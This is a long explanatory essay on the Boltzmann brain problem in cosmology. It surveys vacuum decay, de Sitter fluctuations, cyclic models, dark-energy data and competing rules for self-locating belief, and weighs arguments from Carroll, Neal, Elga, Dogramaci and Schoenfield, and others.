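Whether this happens depends mainly on the masses of the Higgs boson and the top quark, the heaviest known elementary particle. *The Higgs Boson vs. Boltzmann Brains* (Carroll, 2013) describes three cases. If the top quark is light enough, our vacuum is completely stable. If it is heavier, bubbles form but never fill space. If it is very heavy, the universe should have decayed already. Only a narrow range of masses between the last two cases would prevent Boltzmann brains and still allow us to exist, and it requires a top quark mass of about 178 GeV (billion electronvolts).

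The consensus measurement at the time was 173.20 GeV, with an uncertainty of 0.87, so the required 178 GeV was more than five standard errors away. Physicists disagreed about whether this measurement was of exactly the quantity the calculation needs. A separate attempt to measure that quantity gave 176.7 GeV, with an uncertainty of 3.6, so 178 was well within its range. Carroll thought the consensus number was more likely to be right.

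That number puts our vacuum in the region where bubbles form too slowly. Boddy and Carroll tried several measures there, and the brains still dominated in most of them, though at least one version of the causal-patch approach avoided the problem. The calculation also assumes that no undiscovered physics at higher energies affects the Higgs field, an assumption Carroll thought unlikely to hold. The Higgs is therefore unlikely to solve the problem, and nobody has found another field that would make our vacuum decay in time.

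### Does anything happen in empty space?

Decay is unnecessary if empty space never makes Boltzmann brains. Boddy, Carroll and Jason Pollack argue that it doesn't, and that physicists have misled themselves by using the word "fluctuation" too loosely.

An electron in an undisturbed atom has no exact position, but its state doesn't change over time. Someone who repeatedly measured its position, resetting the atom each time, would get scattered results, but the measurements would cause the scatter. The molecules in a box of gas, by contrast, really do move around and occasionally fall into order whether or not anyone is looking, and only this kind of process could assemble a brain.

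In quantum theory, the vacuum of de Sitter space is a stationary state, which means it doesn't change with time. A detector there would register heat because the detector is out of equilibrium and changes as it interacts with the vacuum. Boddy and colleagues argue that after the last detector has gone, nothing is left that could change, so no brains form.

Gott had reached a similar conclusion by a different argument. Observers who move relative to one another in de Sitter space detect different photons, and would therefore see different brains. An accelerating atom also registers heat in flat, empty, perfectly cold space, yet nobody worries about brains forming there. Gott infers that the only real particles are those that a material detector draws out of the vacuum, so someone might see such a brain but could never be one. However, he accepts that brains could also form by tunnelling. He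 argues that tunnelling into new inflating regions produces infinitely more ordinary observers, but this brings back the problem of comparing infinities.

The stationary-state argument has met two kinds of objection, one of which concerns what counts as an event happening. Boddy and colleagues rely on the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics, where an event happens when the quantum state splits into branches that no longer affect each other. Seth Lloyd uses a looser test, under which an event happens if it belongs to one of a set of possible histories that don't interfere with each other. Such sets exist even for a stationary state, and their histories can include the assembly of a brain.

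Carroll replies that under Lloyd's test, Boltzmann brains are inevitable in almost any cosmology, even in flat space with no dark energy and no heat. This makes the test unattractive but doesn't prove it wrong. If it is right, a universe that decayed from de Sitter space into such flat space would keep producing Boltzmann brains.

Charles Bennett and Jess Riedel raise a related possibility. A region that looks stationary by itself might be linked to surroundings that record eventful histories inside it, including ones with observers, and nobody could detect this by examining the region alone. Carroll doubts that ordinary cosmic evolution leads to such a state, but thinks both possibilities deserve more study.

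The other objection is that space may never reach the stationary state. To reach it, space has to lose its last stray particles, which normally happens when they cross the horizon and don't come back. In Dyson, Kleban and Susskind's sealed box, they cannot leave. The box has only about exp(10^122) independent states, and by a quantum version of Poincaré's theorem, a system with finitely many states never stops fluctuating. Boddy and colleagues' argument could still work if there is at least one vacuum without dark energy, as string theory may well allow. The full theory would then have infinitely many states, and our kind of space could reach the stationary state permanently.

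### Universes that start again

In May 2026 Carroll, Nadiia Diachenko and Saakshi Dulani found a way to avoid the brains while keeping the number of states finite. In *Toward a Phenomenologically Acceptable Quantum Cyclic Universe*, they treat the universe as a quantum state that works much like a set of clock hands, one for each energy level, with higher energies turning faster. If the speeds are unrelated, the hands take an extremely long time to return even approximately to where they started. But if every speed is a whole-number multiple of one slow speed, all the hands return to their exact starting positions at the same moment, and they can do so much sooner. A universe that starts with a low-entropy Big Bang then gets back to it before many brains can form.

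The three physicists simulated a miniature universe with 111 states. In each cycle, its entropy had one large drop, back to its starting value, and only small dips otherwise.

For ordinary observers to outnumber the brains in our own universe, the cycle must be shorter than about exp(10^66) years. The paper also gives a rough minimum of 10^10 years, by assuming that the smallest gap between energy levels is no larger than the energy of a photon with a wavelength as long as the horizon. But if the gap is as small as the number of states might suggest, the cycle lasts about exp(10^122) years, and the brains far outnumber ordinary observers. Carroll and colleagues think a much larger gap is entirely reasonable, but they write that they have "no idea" why the energy levels should line up so neatly or why the universe should start with such low entropy.

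Gott mentions an older cyclic model, by Paul Steinhardt and Neil Turok, in which the accelerating phase might last a trillion years before a new Big Bang. That would also be too short a time for a Boltzmann brain to form.

### Is dark energy constant?

The universe could also avoid an eternal de Sitter future without a cycle. If dark energy fades to nothing, the expansion stops accelerating and the horizon's faint heat disappears. If its energy becomes negative, the universe eventually collapses.

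Astronomers describe dark energy by w, the ratio of its pressure to its energy density. A cosmological constant has w = −1 at all times. To test whether w changes, they usually fit the formula w = w0 + wa(1 − a), where a is the size of the universe relative to today. Camilleri, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Supernovae Unite*, fitted it to data from 2,884 exploding stars, the microwave background and galaxy maps, the last mainly from the Dark Energy Spectroscopic Instrument (DESI). They found w0 = −0.86 and wa = −0.60. Taken literally, these values mean that dark energy grew denser until the universe was about three-quarters of its present size, and has become less dense since.

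The preference for this model over a constant was 3.3σ. If dark energy were constant, a result at least that extreme would occur by chance about once in a thousand tries. Physicists normally want 5σ, or about one in two million, to announce a discovery. A Bayesian comparison of the two models showed only a weak preference.

Camilleri and colleagues also trace how earlier results changed when astronomers rechecked the supernova data. All the figures below also include DESI's second data release and measurements of the cosmic microwave background.

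| Supernova sample | First result | After the recheck |
|---|---|---|
| Pantheon+ | 2.8σ | 3.2σ |
| Union3 | 3.8σ | 3.4σ |
| Dark Energy Survey | 4.2σ | 3.2σ |

The highest reported significance has fallen, while the lowest has risen. Other combinations of data give slightly different results. *SPT-3G D1* (2026), an analysis of South Pole Telescope data, finds less than 3σ with two of three supernova samples. Regrouping the DESI galaxies makes little difference, and *A Unified Tracer Analysis of DESI DR2 Baryon Acoustic Oscillations* (2026) gets between 3.2σ and 3.4σ. *Cosmological constraints from the DESI DR1 Bispectrum Full-Shape and DR2 BAO* (2026) finds no significant preference in DESI's data alone, but a 2.8σ preference when they are combined with microwave background data.

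The Dark Energy Survey has also published its final results. The Russian news report *Тёмная энергия теряет хватку?* (Antipov, 2026) gives 2.3σ for the survey combined with DESI, and about 3σ when the microwave background is added. Leaving out one dataset at a time gave figures between 2.3σ and 3.2σ, so no single dataset accounts for all of the signal.

Experts disagree about this evidence. *Dark energy could be fading* (Schilling, 2026) quotes Catherine Heymans, the Astronomer Royal for Scotland, as "very convinced" that the universe is not expanding as expected. George Efstathiou of Cambridge thinks the DESI team's interpretation is wrong, and he is more confident of that than the team is that its result isn't a fluke.

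Even a 5σ result would not rule out Boltzmann brains. The formula for w is a straight line fitted to the past, and nobody knows how far into the future it holds. Dark energy could weaken for a few billion years and then level off at a smaller positive value. Space would then be colder and brains even rarer, but space would still last forever, so this would again be universe B. Boltzmann brains are avoided only if dark energy keeps falling until it reaches zero or below. Carroll (2013) adds that a field that changes this slowly needs very finely tuned parameters of its own.

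### An objection to the entropy argument

In *Why you do not need to worry about the standard argument*, Rovelli and Wolpert (2024) object to the argument's reasoning, not its physics. They have since developed their case with Jordan Scharnhorst. The argument starts with the known laws of motion and everything we can observe now, including our records and memories. It then gives equal weight to every history that fits. This makes it most probable that the present is the low point of an entropy fluctuation, as in Boltzmann's bolder picture, and that our records are accidents.

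But the laws of motion relate what happens at one time to what happens at another, so nobody could have learned them from a single moment. Physicists learned them from records of past experiments, and those records are reliable only if entropy used to be lower. Anyone who trusts the records has therefore already ruled out being a Boltzmann brain, and without that trust there is no reason to believe the laws, and so no argument for being one.

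Rovelli and Wolpert compare this to a murder trial. One video shows Bob in the house when John was shot, and Bob's fingerprints are on the gun. A second video shows a robber taking the gun from Bob's coat and firing it. A jury that never saw the second video would convict Bob. In their view, keeping the laws while throwing out the records that support them is like hiding that video.

This objection works well against Boltzmann's picture of an eternal universe in equilibrium. It works less well against universe B, where physicists trust their records throughout, infer a Big Bang and a cosmological constant from them, and only then calculate that copies of today's brains will form in the distant future. Rovelli and Wolpert would still refuse to conclude that they are such copies, but their objection doesn't reduce the number of copies. They say that it doesn't show the hypothesis is false,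 and that some versions of the hypothesis are self-consistent.

### How live is the hypothesis?

Boltzmann brains will fill our universe only if dark energy settles at a positive value, empty space produces real fluctuations, and neither complete vacuum decay nor a restart of the universe happens first. Carroll and colleagues call a constant dark energy "plausible but not certain", and the 2026 data haven't changed that assessment much. Early decay looks unlikely because it requires a decay rate within a narrow range. Determining whether empty space really fluctuates requires a theory of quantum gravity, which we don't yet have.

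Suppose someone assigns probabilities of 0.5, 0.9 and 0.5 to the three conditions and treats them as independent. Their credence that all three hold is then 0.225, or a little over one in five. These inputs are guesses, and another physicist could reasonably halve or double the result. But to get it below one in a hundred, someone would have to be close to certain that at least one condition fails, and nothing in current physics justifies that much confidence. The result is a credence that the universe keeps producing Boltzmann brains, not a credence that one is a Boltzmann brain oneself.

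## If fluctuation observers dominate, should you think you are one?

Someone with a credence of 0.225 in a universe like B still has to decide how likely they are to be a fluctuation observer if they do live in it. Call the credence in the universe P(B), and the credence that one is a fluctuation observer, given that universe, P(F | B). Universe A contains practically no fluctuation observers, so the overall credence that one is a fluctuation observer is just the product:

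P(F) = P(B) × P(F | B)

If P(F | B) is close to 1, P(F) is about 0.225. If P(F | B) is one in a million, P(F) is about one in four million. P(F) can't exceed P(B), so it can get close to 1 only if P(B) does. Some rules for self-locating credence (how strongly to believe that you are a particular observer, at a particular place and time, within a given world) make this possible because they also change P(B).

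### Three rules, two universes

The philosopher Nick Bostrom's self-sampling assumption is that you should reason as if you were a random sample from all the observers in your reference class, which might be all humans or all intelligent beings. Carroll sets out the standard argument against universe B using the class of all intelligent observers. A randomly chosen observer is almost certain to be ordinary in universe A, but has about an exp(−10^122) chance of being ordinary in universe B. So if your evidence includes the fact that you are an ordinary observer, your credence in B should fall from 0.225 to practically zero.

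But nobody has that evidence. You know only that your surroundings look ordinary, and in universe B they also look ordinary to a huge number of fluctuation observers. Coherent memories like yours are rarer among fluctuations than among evolved observers, so they still count against B, but by a smaller factor. The choice of reference class matters even more. If the class contains only observers with exactly your memories and sensations, everyone in it has your evidence, so the evidence is equally probable in both universes and P(B) stays at 0.225. In universe B, nearly everyone in that class is a fluctuation, so P(F | B) is close to 1.

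The self-indication assumption is that your existence is evidence that there are many observers. To apply it, you multiply each theory's prior by the number of observers the theory predicts, which raises the odds on B by a factor of about exp(10^122). Carroll notes that this cancels the penalty from the standard argument. But the penalty cancels only if your evidence is that you are ordinary. If your evidence is just your memories and sensations, the two assumptions together weight each universe by the number of observers who share them. Universe A has at most a few such observers and universe B has about exp(10^122), so P(B) and P(F) are both very close to 1.

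Bostrom objects to the self-indication assumption with the case of the Presumptuous Philosopher. Two theories fit the data equally well, but one predicts ten trillion intelligent species and the other predicts ten. A philosopher who accepts the assumption would consider the first theory a trillion times more likely. No ordinary experiment could change the philosopher's mind, because the chance that someone had botched or faked it would always be greater than one in a trillion.

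Neal (2006), in *Puzzles of Anthropic Reasoning Resolved Using Full Non-indexical Conditioning*, rejects both assumptions and proposes a rule that needs no reference class. You take into account that someone with all your memories exists, but not that this someone is you. The rule explains how we can learn from experiments in a large universe, where some physicist somewhere is bound to have got a badly wrong result. Someone with all your memories, including your memory of the result, is much more likely to exist if the result is correct. This works as long as the universe is too small to contain near-copies of you who remember a different result.

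Universe B is large enough that somebody in it almost certainly has your memories. Neal estimates that a brain could hold about 10^(3 × 10^10) different sets of memories, even if each neuron stored only one bit. If all sets were equally likely, the chance that one of the at most 10^124 observers in universe A had yours would be about 10^(−3 × 10^10). Applied literally, Neal's rule therefore multiplies the odds on B by about 10^(3 × 10^10), and P(B) again becomes practically 1. Evolved memories aren't random strings, so the true factor is smaller, but it would have to be billions of orders of magnitude smaller to change the result.

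Neal doesn't recommend using the rule this way. In a universe that contains every possible set of memories, someone with your memories exists whatever else is true, so the rule can no longer be used to choose between theories. Neal suspects that infinite universes will either disappear from physics or turn out not to matter for such questions, and advises ignoring them for now.

Carroll also appeals to Neal's rule, but he uses it to locate an observer within a theory, while Neal uses it to compare theories. Carroll gives A and B comparable priors, considers only the observers in each universe who have exactly your data, and divides credence equally among them. In universes of moderate size, Neal's original rule gives the same results as the self-sampling and self-indication assumptions combined. Carroll says that the rule avoids the Presumptuous Philosopher problem, but this is true only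 of his version. Neal concedes that the original favours theories with more observers in much the same way, but argues that this is not reason enough to reject it.

### The argument for equal credence

Carroll's equal division applies the indifference principle, which Adam Elga proposed in 2004 and David Builes has since defended. Under this principle, if two places in the same world are both compatible with your evidence, you should give them equal credence. It applies only within a world, so it doesn't change P(B), but it makes P(F | B) close to 1.

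The best argument for it is about disagreement. Dogramaci and Schoenfield (2024), in *Why I Am Not A Boltzmann Brain*, report that Builes appeals to intuitions about people who share all their evidence. Suppose a machine copies Ann in her sleep, and the two women wake in identical rooms and talk by phone. They know that exactly one of them is the original. If each is 90 per cent sure that she is the original, they disagree, although they have the same evidence and neither has reason to trust herself more than the other. They can avoid this only if each has a credence of one half. Neal tests rules such as self-sampling similarly, by asking whether companions who share all their information would reach the same conclusions.

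The argument is less convincing for Boltzmann brains. The two women have equally good memories of the same real past and can compare them. A Boltzmann brain's memories don't record anything that happened, and it has no one to compare them with. An ordinary observer may therefore have reason to treat its own position differently from a Boltzmann brain's, even though the two feel the same from the inside.

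### Life on Jupiter

Hartle and Srednicki (2007), in *Are We Typical?*, attack the idea that we should reason as if we had been picked at random. They compare a theory on which intelligent beings live in Jupiter's atmosphere with a theory on which nobody does. Carroll supposes that the two theories start out equally likely and that there are 10^12 Jovians if any exist. There were about 6.6 billion humans in 2007, so if Jovians existed, a randomly chosen intelligent being in the solar system would have had only about a 0.65 per cent chance of being human. Self-sampling among all intelligent beings would therefore cut the credence in Jovians from 50 per cent to about 0.65 per cent before anyone had looked at Jupiter.

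Hartle and Srednicki call this the selection fallacy. No process chose us from a pool of humans and Jovians. Beings on Earth noticed that they existed and called themselves human. If noticing this were a random draw, two human physicists would count as two draws, and the penalty on the theory that predicts many Jovians would be squared. In their view, the only relevant evidence is that humans with our data exist, and both theories predict that equally well.

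Garriga and Vilenkin (2007), in *Prediction and explanation in the multiverse*, reply that the self-indication assumption removes the absurd conclusion. It raises the probability of the theory with Jovians by exactly the factor by which self-sampling lowers it, so being human gives no information about Jupiter. This works, but anyone who adopts the assumption for this reason must also accept its consequences for universe B.

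In *Typicality Defended*, Page (2007) agrees that a theory isn't wrong merely because it makes us atypical, but insists that the probabilities a theory gives to all possible observations should add up to 1. Suppose a universe goes through 100 cycles, ten red and ninety blue, with observers in each. The probability that someone sees red is 1, and so is the probability that someone sees blue, so the two add up to 2. If they must add up to 1, the natural choice is 0.1 for red and 0.9 for blue. Seeing red then favours a rival theory with 100 red cycles by ten to one, whereas knowing only that someone saw red favours neither theory.

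An example from Dogramaci and Schoenfield supports Page. An urn contains three marbles, and you know that at least one is red and at least one is blue. Many other people have drawn from it, and you are sure that some of them saw red. If you draw a red marble, your credence that most of the marbles are red should rise from 1/2 to 2/3. Learning only that somebody drew red would not have changed your credence, because you already knew that. Your own observation therefore matters as evidence even when you learn nothing new about which observations people have made in general.

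In *Science in a Very Large Universe* (2009), Srednicki and Hartle accept that the mere existence of our data can't distinguish between theories once the universe is large enough. They therefore add a xerographic distribution, which specifies how likely we are to be each copy of our data. No physical theory can supply this distribution, because even a complete description of the universe wouldn't include which copy is us. Physicists have to assume one and use observations to test it together with the theory.

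This lets a believer in universe B avoid concluding that they are a fluctuation. Under a uniform distribution over the copies, we are almost certainly fluctuations and should expect our surroundings to dissolve. But Srednicki and Hartle (2010) point out in *The Xerographic Distribution* that we can instead give Boltzmann brains zero weight, as a working assumption that our records are accurate. All of science already relies on that assumption. Other uneven distributions are possible, such as one that favours locations with short descriptions. *Realism about the external world* describes a more radical view, on which an observer is a pattern with no location in any world, so there is no distribution over copies to choose.

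Carroll thinks that giving fluctuation observers a weight of zero is cheating. Selecting only ordinary observers depends on a fact about their origins that none of them can check, unlike selecting observers by the data they have. It also excludes people in a galaxy-sized fluctuation who have correctly worked out the local laws of physics. Srednicki and Hartle defend the assumption that we are ordinary observers because it leads to successful predictions, without claiming to know that it is true. Predictive success is a good reason for a physicist to work with the assumption but a weaker reason to believe it.

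### Does waiting a moment settle the question?

Carroll presents the obvious test in a dialogue between a worried scientist and a calm one. The calm scientist argues that if the microwave background were a random fluctuation near the telescope, it would soon be gone, then waits a second, looks again, and finds it still there. The worried scientist is not persuaded, because in universe B almost everyone who remembers waiting and finding the background still there is also a fluctuation. Chance can produce the memory of a successful test along with the rest of the data.

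The physicist Jacques Distler (2013), in the discussion under the blog post *Zombies*, argues that waiting can show you are probably not a Boltzmann brain. Let δ be your prior credence that you are not one, and ε the tiny chance that a Boltzmann brain survives another microsecond. If you still exist after n microseconds, the odds that you are a Boltzmann brain are ε^n(1 − δ) to δ. Even with δ = 10^−50 and ε = 10^−10, your credence that you are one falls to one half after five microseconds and to about 10^−10 after six.

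This assumes that you really lived through those microseconds, which is what the worried scientist doubts. It also assumes that survival is equally unlikely in every microsecond, which is false for larger fluctuations. A fluctuation the size of a solar system can keep someone alive for a lifetime. Such fluctuations are much rarer than bare brains, but the people in them still vastly outnumber ordinary observers in universe B. Someone who has really waited eighty years can rule out being a bare brain, but under the indifference principle should still expect to be in a larger fluctuation.

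Srednicki replies to Distler that even a successful test wouldn't show which assumption to give up. It would count against universe B combined with a uniform distribution over copies, so either the cosmology or the distribution could be wrong. If you divide your 0.225 equally between B with a uniform distribution and B with all the weight on ordinary observers, and waiting eliminates the uniform version, P(B) falls to about 0.127. If you had ruled out uneven distributions from the start, P(B) would fall to practically zero. Distler concludes that Boltzmann brains can't help us choose between cosmologies. Srednicki leans the same way but sees no compelling argument on either side.

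### Starting from trust

Dogramaci and Schoenfield accept, for the sake of argument, that the evidence strongly supports a universe full of Boltzmann brains, but they deny that it supports thinking you are one. They assume that before you learned any cosmology, you were justified in thinking you were very unlikely to be a Boltzmann brain. If the prior odds were 1 to 100, your evidence would have to be 100 times more probable for a Boltzmann brain than for an ordinary observer to make the odds even. In fact it is less probable for a Boltzmann brain, which could have any jumble of sensations, while an ordinary observer's experiences have to be coherent enough to track a real environment. If your evidence is instead about the world around you, such as an apple within reach, the result is the same, because most Boltzmann brains have nothing around them.

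This argument conflicts with the indifference principle. If P(F) is at most 0.01 and the evidence raises P(B) to 0.8, then P(F | B) is at most 0.0125, whereas indifference puts it close to 1. Someone who accepts indifference will reply that a low prior for being a fluctuation was reasonable only with an equally low prior for universe B. Dogramaci and Schoenfield therefore need a separate reason to reject the principle.

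They offer a proof that indifference has absurd consequences. Under indifference, you are more likely to be a Boltzmann brain if most brains with your evidence are Boltzmann brains. It follows that your credence that most of them are should be higher if you suppose that you are a Boltzmann brain than if you suppose that you are an ordinary observer. But a Boltzmann brain's experiences are random and are no evidence about cosmology, so if you suppose that you are one, your credence should stay at its low starting value, below one half. If you suppose that you are ordinary, it should be even lower. So even someone who took for granted that they were ordinary, and saw a sky full of Boltzmann brains, could not reasonably believe that these brains were the majority.

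The weak step is the claim that the credence stays low if you are a Boltzmann brain. Dogramaci and Schoenfield argue that being one is a single data point, and that a single data point can't make a wildly improbable hypothesis likely. But universe A has practically no Boltzmann brains, while almost every observer in universe B is one, so under indifference it favours B over A by a factor of at least exp(10^66). Someone who supposed they were a Boltzmann brain should therefore be almost certain of B. The proof then implies only that an ordinary observer should be slightly less certain, which isn't absurd.

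Their diagnosis of why indifference seems right is more persuasive. The principle is appealing because it seems that you should reason about yourself as you would about a randomly chosen duplicate. But your own evidence may still be good if you suppose that a random duplicate is a Boltzmann brain, whereas it is worthless if you suppose that you are one. So "I" and "a random duplicate of me" are not interchangeable.

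Schwarz, in *Are we living in a computer simulation?* (2026), rejects indifference for a similar reason. What we know from physics includes that we live on a planet, and a Boltzmann brain doesn't. So nobody can be confident of all that physics and also think that, given the physics, they are probably a Boltzmann brain. We must give up either indifference or our trust in empirical methods. A defender of indifference could answer that the physics that predicts Boltzmann brains describes the universe but leaves open where in it we are. Schwarz admits that giving sceptical scenarios a very low prior begs the question against the sceptic, but thinks we shouldn't try to argue on the sceptic's terms. This position is coherent, but it won't persuade anyone who thinks physics supports this particular scenario.

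### Does real contact with the world help?

So far, both sides have mostly assumed that you and a Boltzmann brain with your experiences have the same evidence. Externalists about evidence, such as Timothy Williamson, deny this. They hold that when you see an apple, your evidence includes the fact that an apple is there, which a brain hallucinating an apple doesn't have. If so, your evidence rules out that you are a brain in the void, and the indifference principle doesn't require you to give that possibility any credence.

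This deals with bare brains, but not with larger fluctuations. As Dogramaci and Schoenfield note, most observers in such a universe who have a real desk and a real computer in front of them are also products of chance. They see the desk correctly and are wrong only about what lies beyond the room. Excluding the bare brains therefore does little to improve the odds that you are not a fluctuation. Your evidence could exclude the rooms as well only if it included facts about distant places and the past, such as that a factory made the desk. Some externalists would say that it does, because you know such facts, but whether you know them is what is in dispute.

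Bradford Saad defends a more radical externalism, on which consciousness itself depends on a brain's surroundings. A bare brain might have no experiences, in which case you couldn't be one. Larger fluctuations limit this reply in the same way, since a person in a fluctuated room has surroundings. The reply could exclude that person too only if consciousness depended on the distant past.

Dogramaci and Schoenfield's own argument has a similar limit. They count anyone who isn't massively deceived about their nearby surroundings as an ordinary observer, and they don't try to defend our beliefs about where our galaxy came from.

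### Which combinations lead where

The table starts from a credence of 0.225 in universe B and takes your evidence to be exactly your present memories and sensations.

| Rules | Credence in universe B | Credence that you are a fluctuation |
|---|---|---|
| Self-sampling among all intelligent observers | Close to 0 | Close to 0 |
| Indifference among observers with your evidence, as Carroll uses it | 0.225 | About 0.225 |
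| Self-sampling plus self-indication | Close to 1 | Close to 1 |
| Neal's own rule plus indifference | Close to 1 | Close to 1 |
| Neal's own rule, with a low prior for being a fluctuation and no indifference | Close to 1 | Close to 0 |
| No shift between theories, with all the weight on ordinary observers | 0.225 | 0 |

A credence close to 1 that you are a fluctuation requires both a rule that favours universes with more observers and an equal division of credence within each universe. Without the rule, your credence can't rise above its original 0.225, and if you don't divide credence equally, it can stay low even when you are certain that you live in universe B. Carroll's combination is the awkward one because it leaves a more than one-in-five chance that your memories are false, including your memories of the physics used to calculate that chance.

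## Is a theory dominated by Boltzmann brains self-defeating?

Carroll thinks a theory is at fault if believing it gives people reason to doubt the physics behind it. He calls this fault cognitive instability and credits the idea to the philosopher David Albert. Such a theory could be true, but nobody could believe it for good reasons, because believing it removes those reasons.

Carroll's argument has five steps:

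1. Your evidence seems to support a cosmology in which fluctuation observers with exactly your memories and sensations vastly outnumber ordinary ones.
2. If that cosmology is true, you should divide your credence equally among everyone with those memories and sensations, so you are almost certainly a fluctuation.
3. If you are a fluctuation, chance put your memories together, and what you think you know about physics almost certainly has no connection with the world beyond your immediate surroundings.
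4. So if you accept the cosmology, you have no reason to trust the evidence that led you to it.
5. A theory that you can't accept without losing your reasons for it doesn't deserve serious credence.

Carroll's argument differs from the standard one against universe B, which is that I would be a Boltzmann brain there, I am not one, so I don't live there. Carroll's doesn't need the premise that I am not a Boltzmann brain, which nobody can check. It also doesn't show that the theory is false. If we do live in universe B, huge numbers of fluctuations go through Carroll's five steps and wrongly conclude that they don't live there.

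### A prior of zero

Carroll argues that more evidence can't help, because in universe B the new evidence would probably be a fluctuation too. He therefore proposes giving cognitively unstable cosmologies a prior of zero, or very close to it, partly for the practical reason that nobody can do science while doubting every record. The rule rejects the whole cosmology, not just the possibility that you are one of its fluctuations. Carroll adds that many ordinary people also have false memories or mistaken ideas about physics, and that it would be hard to distinguish them from observers misled by chance.

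Cosmologists who follow this rule should modify an unstable model until the problem disappears, or look for a better one. Shimon (2025), in *Disentangling the Cosmic/Comoving Duality*, uses the rule to choose between two descriptions of the same universe. In the usual one, space expands and particle masses stay fixed. In the other, space stays the same size while masses grow and atoms shrink. No measurement can distinguish the two. Because heavier brains are exponentially less likely to form by chance, Shimon concludes that ordinary observers outnumber Boltzmann brains in the second description, and so prefers it. But if the descriptions are equivalent, the same number of brains must form in both, so switching between them can't remove any.

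In *Effective Realism and the Problem of Boltzmann Brains*, Maggiani reports the philosopher Matthew Kotzen's objection that a theory can be unstable without being improbable. Suppose a secret group controls all your evidence, including any evidence about the group itself. You could never have good evidence that the group exists, so the theory that it exists is as unstable as universe B. But if the theory were plausible in itself and explained what you see, it might still deserve more than a tiny credence.

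Page (2017), in *Bayes Keeps Boltzmann Brains at Bay*, agrees that these theories are unstable but finds it "a bit disturbing" to need a separate principle to reject them. A Bayesian normally gives simpler theories higher priors and then updates on the evidence. Carroll's rule instead lowers a theory's prior because of what the theory implies about the person assessing it. No evidence can raise a prior of zero, either, because Bayes's theorem multiplies the prior by the likelihood. A prior slightly above zero avoids this problem only if strong enough evidence could make the theory credible, which would defeat the purpose of the rule.

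Elga (2024), in *Bracketing and Boltzmann Brains*, objects that the rule would seem to let people control the future. If instability is the problem, the rule should also cover worlds full of other deceived observers, such as simulated people with false memories. Humans may one day decide how many of those observers exist. Suppose a government plans to build a computer that will create enormous numbers of deceived minds if and only if its sensors detect a nuclear war. The rule gives practically no credence to worlds that contain so many of these minds. The government must therefore expect either that every attempt to build the system will mysteriously fail or that there will never be a nuclear war.

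Suppose the chance of a nuclear war is 10 per cent, and the system has a 99 per cent chance of working whether or not war breaks out. The rule excludes the 9.9 per cent of cases in which there is a war and the system works. Of the remaining 90.1 per cent, only 0.1 percentage points involve a war, so installing the sensors is enough to lower the credence in war from 10 per cent to about 0.11 per cent.

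The rule could instead exclude every world in which such minds might come to exist, but then it would also exclude many worlds in which nobody ever creates them. Elga admits that the objection is "far from decisive", and a defender of Carroll could limit the rule to fundamental theories of physics. But that limit looks arbitrary, because Carroll's reason for the rule was that believers would lose their grounds for belief, and this applies equally to simulated minds and Boltzmann brains.

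### The pill that scrambles labels

Elga (2025) argued in *Boltzmann brains and cognitive instability* that the instability is an illusion, in which case it needs no remedy.

The instability seems to arise whether or not you think you are a Boltzmann brain. If you are confident that you are one, you must think that chance produced your evidence. This is like being sure that it is 8:17 because of a clock that you know shows random times. But if you are confident that you are not one, you should trust your evidence, accept that Boltzmann brains dominate, and conclude by indifference that you probably are one.

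Elga looks for the mistake in a simpler case. You swallow a pill from a bottle that you are fairly sure contains aspirin, then read the label. It describes a drug called Labelscramble, which makes people hallucinate random drug descriptions on pill bottles. If you have taken Labelscramble, you can't trust what you read, but if you haven't, you should trust it, and it implies that you have. Elga uses Bayes's theorem to work out what you should believe in three versions of the story.

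In version 1, you were certain beforehand that the label was accurate, that no other hallucinogen was around, and that your eyesight was otherwise perfect. Without the drug, you could not have seen the word "Labelscramble". Even if the drug would make you hallucinate that word only once in a billion times, you should be certain that you took it. You can conclude this without trusting the label, because you only need to know that you were more likely to see that word with the drug than without it. Seeing it is evidence both that your eyes are unreliable and that they happened to be right this time.

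Version 2 allows many explanations that Elga calls "fishy", such as a different drug, failing eyesight or a mix-up at the factory. Suppose there are fifty, including Labelscramble, all equally likely at first and all equally likely to make you see these words. If you would be far less likely to see the words were none of the fifty true, you should become almost certain that one of them is true. But your credence in Labelscramble should be only about one in fifty.

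In version 3, a mislabelled bottle always carries the label of a real drug, picked at random, while Labelscramble makes you see 100 random characters. With 20,000 real drugs, a mislabelled bottle has a 1 in 20,000 chance of carrying the Labelscramble label. With 27 possible characters, the chance of hallucinating that label's exact text is about 1 in 10^143. Reading a clear description of Labelscramble is therefore almost conclusive evidence that you haven't taken it.

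All three versions have a stable answer, but the answer differs between them because the words on the label are more or less likely under each explanation.

### A small universe or a Boltzmann brain?

Elga applies the same method to Boltzmann brains. Let E be everything you now seem to experience and remember, including the evidence for a huge universe. If you reject the indifference principle, you can believe in a universe full of Boltzmann brains and still be confident that you are human, so there is no instability. If you accept the principle, you have to give up the idea that you are an ordinary human in such a universe. Two main possibilities remain. In SmallHuman, the universe is too small to contain any Boltzmann brains, and you are an ordinary human. In LargeBB, the universe contains many Boltzmann brains, and you are one.

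Neither hypothesis makes E likely. A human in a small universe would rarely have exactly your experiences, because they are very specific and include misleading evidence about cosmology. A Boltzmann brain would rarely have them either, because it could have any experience, and nearly all of these would be gibberish, like the random characters in version 3. The table illustrates the consequences with invented numbers. It adds a third hypothesis, Conspiracy, in which everyone you have ever met is an actor and all the science you have heard is fake.

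| Hypothesis | Prior | Chance of E, if E is moderate evidence for a large universe | Final credence | Chance of E, if E is overwhelming evidence for one | Final credence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmallHuman | About 0.5 | 10^−20 | Almost 1 | 10^−60 | 5 × 10^−34 |
| LargeBB | About 0.5 | 10^−50 | 10^−30 | 10^−50 | 5 × 10^−24 |
| Conspiracy | 10^−9 | 10^−18 | 2 × 10^−7 | 10^−18 | Almost 1 |

With moderate evidence, it is rational to conclude that the universe is small, even though the cosmological data seem to suggest that it is large. Being confident that you are human doesn't lead back to the conclusion that the universe is large, so the reasoning never enters a loop.

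With overwhelming evidence, LargeBB becomes ten billion times more credible than SmallHuman, but Conspiracy is more credible than either. In practice, Conspiracy would share its credence with other deceptions, such as your being insane or a brain in a vat. As in version 2, you should then think that something is badly wrong without being sure what. LargeBB could be the most credible hypothesis only if E were much more likely for a Boltzmann brain than under any rival deception. Elga finds this implausible, but adds that belief in LargeBB would then be stable, for the same reason as in version 1.

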